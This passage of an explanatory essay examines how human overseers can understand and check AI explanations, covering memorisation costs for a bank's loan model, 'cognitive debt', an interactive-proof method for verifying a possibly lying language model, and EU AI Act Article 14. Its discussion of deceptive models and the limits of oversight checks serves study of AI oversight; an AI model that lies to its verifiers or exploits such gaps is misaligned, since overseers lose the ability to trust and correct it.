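The number of explanations affects both columns, so halving it halves the total. After that, the time per answer matters most, because it is the assumption most likely to be badly wrong. An overseer can probably recall the debt limit in eight seconds, but probably can't work out in that time which applicants the model would accept if the bank raised it. What-if questions took people much longer in the experiments with rules about aliens. If her answers took 30 seconds on average, the total would be more than 11 hours. The bank needs the slow questions to test whether she can use the explanation or only repeat it.

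Reading speed matters less. An overseer who read half as fast, or read everything twice, would need another 83 minutes. Shorter explanations also save little time unless they come with fewer questions. With these figures, recall takes longer than reading when an explanation has more than five questions.

The calculation leaves out the work of preparing the questions. If somebody spends a minute writing or checking each one, that adds 200 minutes, although all the overseers can use the same questions. It also assumes that the overseer completes every review, which many volunteers on Quantum Country did not do.

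Whether the bank can spare four hours of an overseer's time depends on how often 20 new explanations arrive. If they arrive every week, reading and recall take up a tenth of a 40-hour week. If they arrive every day, they take up half of each working day. One explanation of a general rule takes about 12 minutes, spread over several months. The bank could easily have every overseer learn the loan rule by heart, but not a separate report on each application.

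### Do overseers need to remember explanations?

Memorising the loan rule can save an overseer time, even though she can reread it whenever she likes. On the assumptions above, six reviews of one explanation take eight minutes, about as long as reading it twice more, so learning it saves time if she would otherwise go back to the full text more than twice. The reviews waste time if she never needs the explanation again or only needs to look up one number.

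Remembering saves time, but it matters more because people reread a text only when something makes them think they should, and the report that leaves out the applicant's debt gives them no reason to. With a checklist of what the report should state, such as income, collateral, sector and debt, an overseer could catch this omission without relying on memory, but a checklist covers only the problems its author thought of.

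Memory also lets an overseer compare a new explanation with earlier ones. Suppose one report counts a farm's collateral because farming is a listed sector, and a report six weeks later ignores another farm's collateral because farming is not listed. Each report makes sense alone, but someone who remembers the first will see that either the model has changed or one of the reports is wrong. Software could search old reports for such contradictions, but somebody would have to decide in advance what to look for. An overseer only needs to remember the earlier report well enough to look it up. She should do so before raising an alarm, because memory can mislead, as it did the people who added events to stories they had heard a month before.

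These arguments are plausible, but the evidence for them is indirect. Nobody has tested whether overseers who have learned an explanation notice more problems than overseers who have only the text or a checklist.

Another argument against memorising is that an organisation can divide the work. One person might know the sectors and another the debt limits, while developers follow the model's behaviour over time. Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, describes how this can fail in software teams. She uses the term cognitive debt for the understanding that developers lose, or never gain, when they build software too quickly, in contrast to technical debt, which means shortcuts in the code itself. Even if an AI agent writes clear code, the people responsible for it may no longer know what the program is supposed to do or how to change it safely.

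Storey saw this happen in a course where student teams built products over a semester. By the seventh or eighth week, one team could not make simple changes without breaking something else. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey talked to them, nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts were meant to work together. Rereading the code could not solve this, because the reasons had never been in it.

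This is one teacher's account of one team, and Storey says researchers still need to work out how to measure cognitive debt. Her suggested remedy would still let a team divide the work. She suggests that at least one person on the team fully understand each AI-written change before its release, and that the team record what changed and why. She also warns against depending on knowledge that only one or two people have. At the bank, one specialist could master each new version of the loan model, but a second person should know enough to take over if the specialist leaves.

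### Checking a claim without understanding it

An overseer might not need to understand an explanation if she could test its conclusion. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) adapts an idea from computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying. The verifier can make small checks and become nearly certain that a claim is true, without being able to produce or follow the whole argument.

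Their main example is a conference schedule that a language model claims is free of conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, for example, that two sessions with the same speaker must not overlap. She then picks one at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If there are 100 requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, each random check has at least a 1% chance of finding a broken one, whatever the model replies.

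She rejects the schedule if it fails any check. She also keeps a score that starts at 1, and multiplies it by 1/*q̄* each time the schedule passes a check. *q̄* is the highest chance that a bad schedule would pass a check, allowing for her own mistakes. It equals 1 − *c*(1 − *q*), where *c* is the lowest chance that she does the check correctly and *q* is the highest chance that a bad schedule passes a check done correctly. She accepts the schedule once the score reaches 1/*δ*, where *δ* is the risk she is willing to take of accepting a bad one.

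With 100 requirements, *q* is 0.99. If the organiser does nine out of ten checks correctly, *q̄* is 0.991. To limit the risk to 5%, her score has to reach 20, which takes 332 passed checks in a row. Zhang and colleagues imagine an organiser with the patience for 20 checks. Each additional check also gives her another chance to reject a good schedule by mistake.

The method works much better when each check reveals more. To test whether a model has multiplied two large tables of numbers correctly, a person can use a quick random check that catches a wrong answer at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues suppose that someone who did the whole multiplication herself would get it right about 94% of the time, which leaves a 6% risk of accepting a wrong answer. With the same total effort, five quick checks would lower the risk to about 3%. These figures depend on assumptions about how reliably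 people do each kind of work.

The guarantee holds only under certain conditions:

- The claim must be definitely true or false, and must not change during the review.
- Each check must have a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model replies.
- The person must carry out each check correctly with at least a known probability.
- She must have time for enough checks to reach the required score.

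"This decision follows the loan rule" meets the first condition, and the overseer can test it by checking four facts. "This was a good decision" meets it only if the bank has defined what counts as a good decision. The third condition is hard to establish for anyone, since we can't tell from a person's average success rate how she will do late in the day or when a model's reply confuses her.

Zhang and colleagues have not tried the method on people. They also studied looser exchanges between language models, in which one model questioned another about its answer without prescribed checks. On very hard exam questions, one questioning model accepted unchanged 32% of the initially wrong answers and only 25% of the initially right ones. A different pair of models did much better, accepting 37% of wrong answers and 74% of right ones. Asking questions therefore doesn't protect a reviewer who lacks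 the knowledge to judge the replies.

Even when the conditions hold, the organiser learns only that the schedule probably has no conflicts. She couldn't say what would happen if a speaker cancelled. Similarly, an overseer could verify a hundred loan decisions and still be unable to predict the next one or notice a problem that wasn't on her list.

### What the law asks overseers to understand

The bank may also have to justify a decision long after making it, for example when an applicant complains. According to the "comprehension decay" argument, explanations written by language models make this harder because they are easy to read but may not describe what the model computed. Despite its name, the argument is not about forgetting. An accurate record of how the model reached the decision would help more than remembering an explanation that might be false.

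Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is about overseeing systems while they are in use. In the current text from the European Commission, it requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor how it operates
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output
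- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the tools available for this
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

The article doesn't mention memory. Its reference to tools suggests that an overseer may look things up when she interprets an output. But one purpose of monitoring is "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". An overseer can only notice something unexpected if she already has an idea of what the system normally does, and that is easier to remember than to look up each time. A bank could reasonably interpret the article to mean that its overseers should know the general rule from memory and may look up the details.

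Article 14 also requires that people be able to oversee systems effectively, but it doesn't require evidence that anyone does. A provider could supply a clear manual and a stop button, and the overseers could still remember nothing of the manual a month later. The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

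These requirements do not apply yet. A regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone high-risk systems, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of products such as medical devices and lifts. The first group includes systems that assess creditworthiness, so the 2027 date would probably apply to the bank's model. If the bank starts using the model before then, the requirements will apply only if somebody significantly changes its design afterwards.

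The same regulation weakened a general duty on organisations that use AI to train their staff. They previously had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, and now have to take measures to support that knowledge. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that organisations using high-risk systems must still ensure that their overseers are competent. The bank will therefore have to decide what a competent overseer of its loan model needs to know, and whether to test her with or without the rule in front of her.
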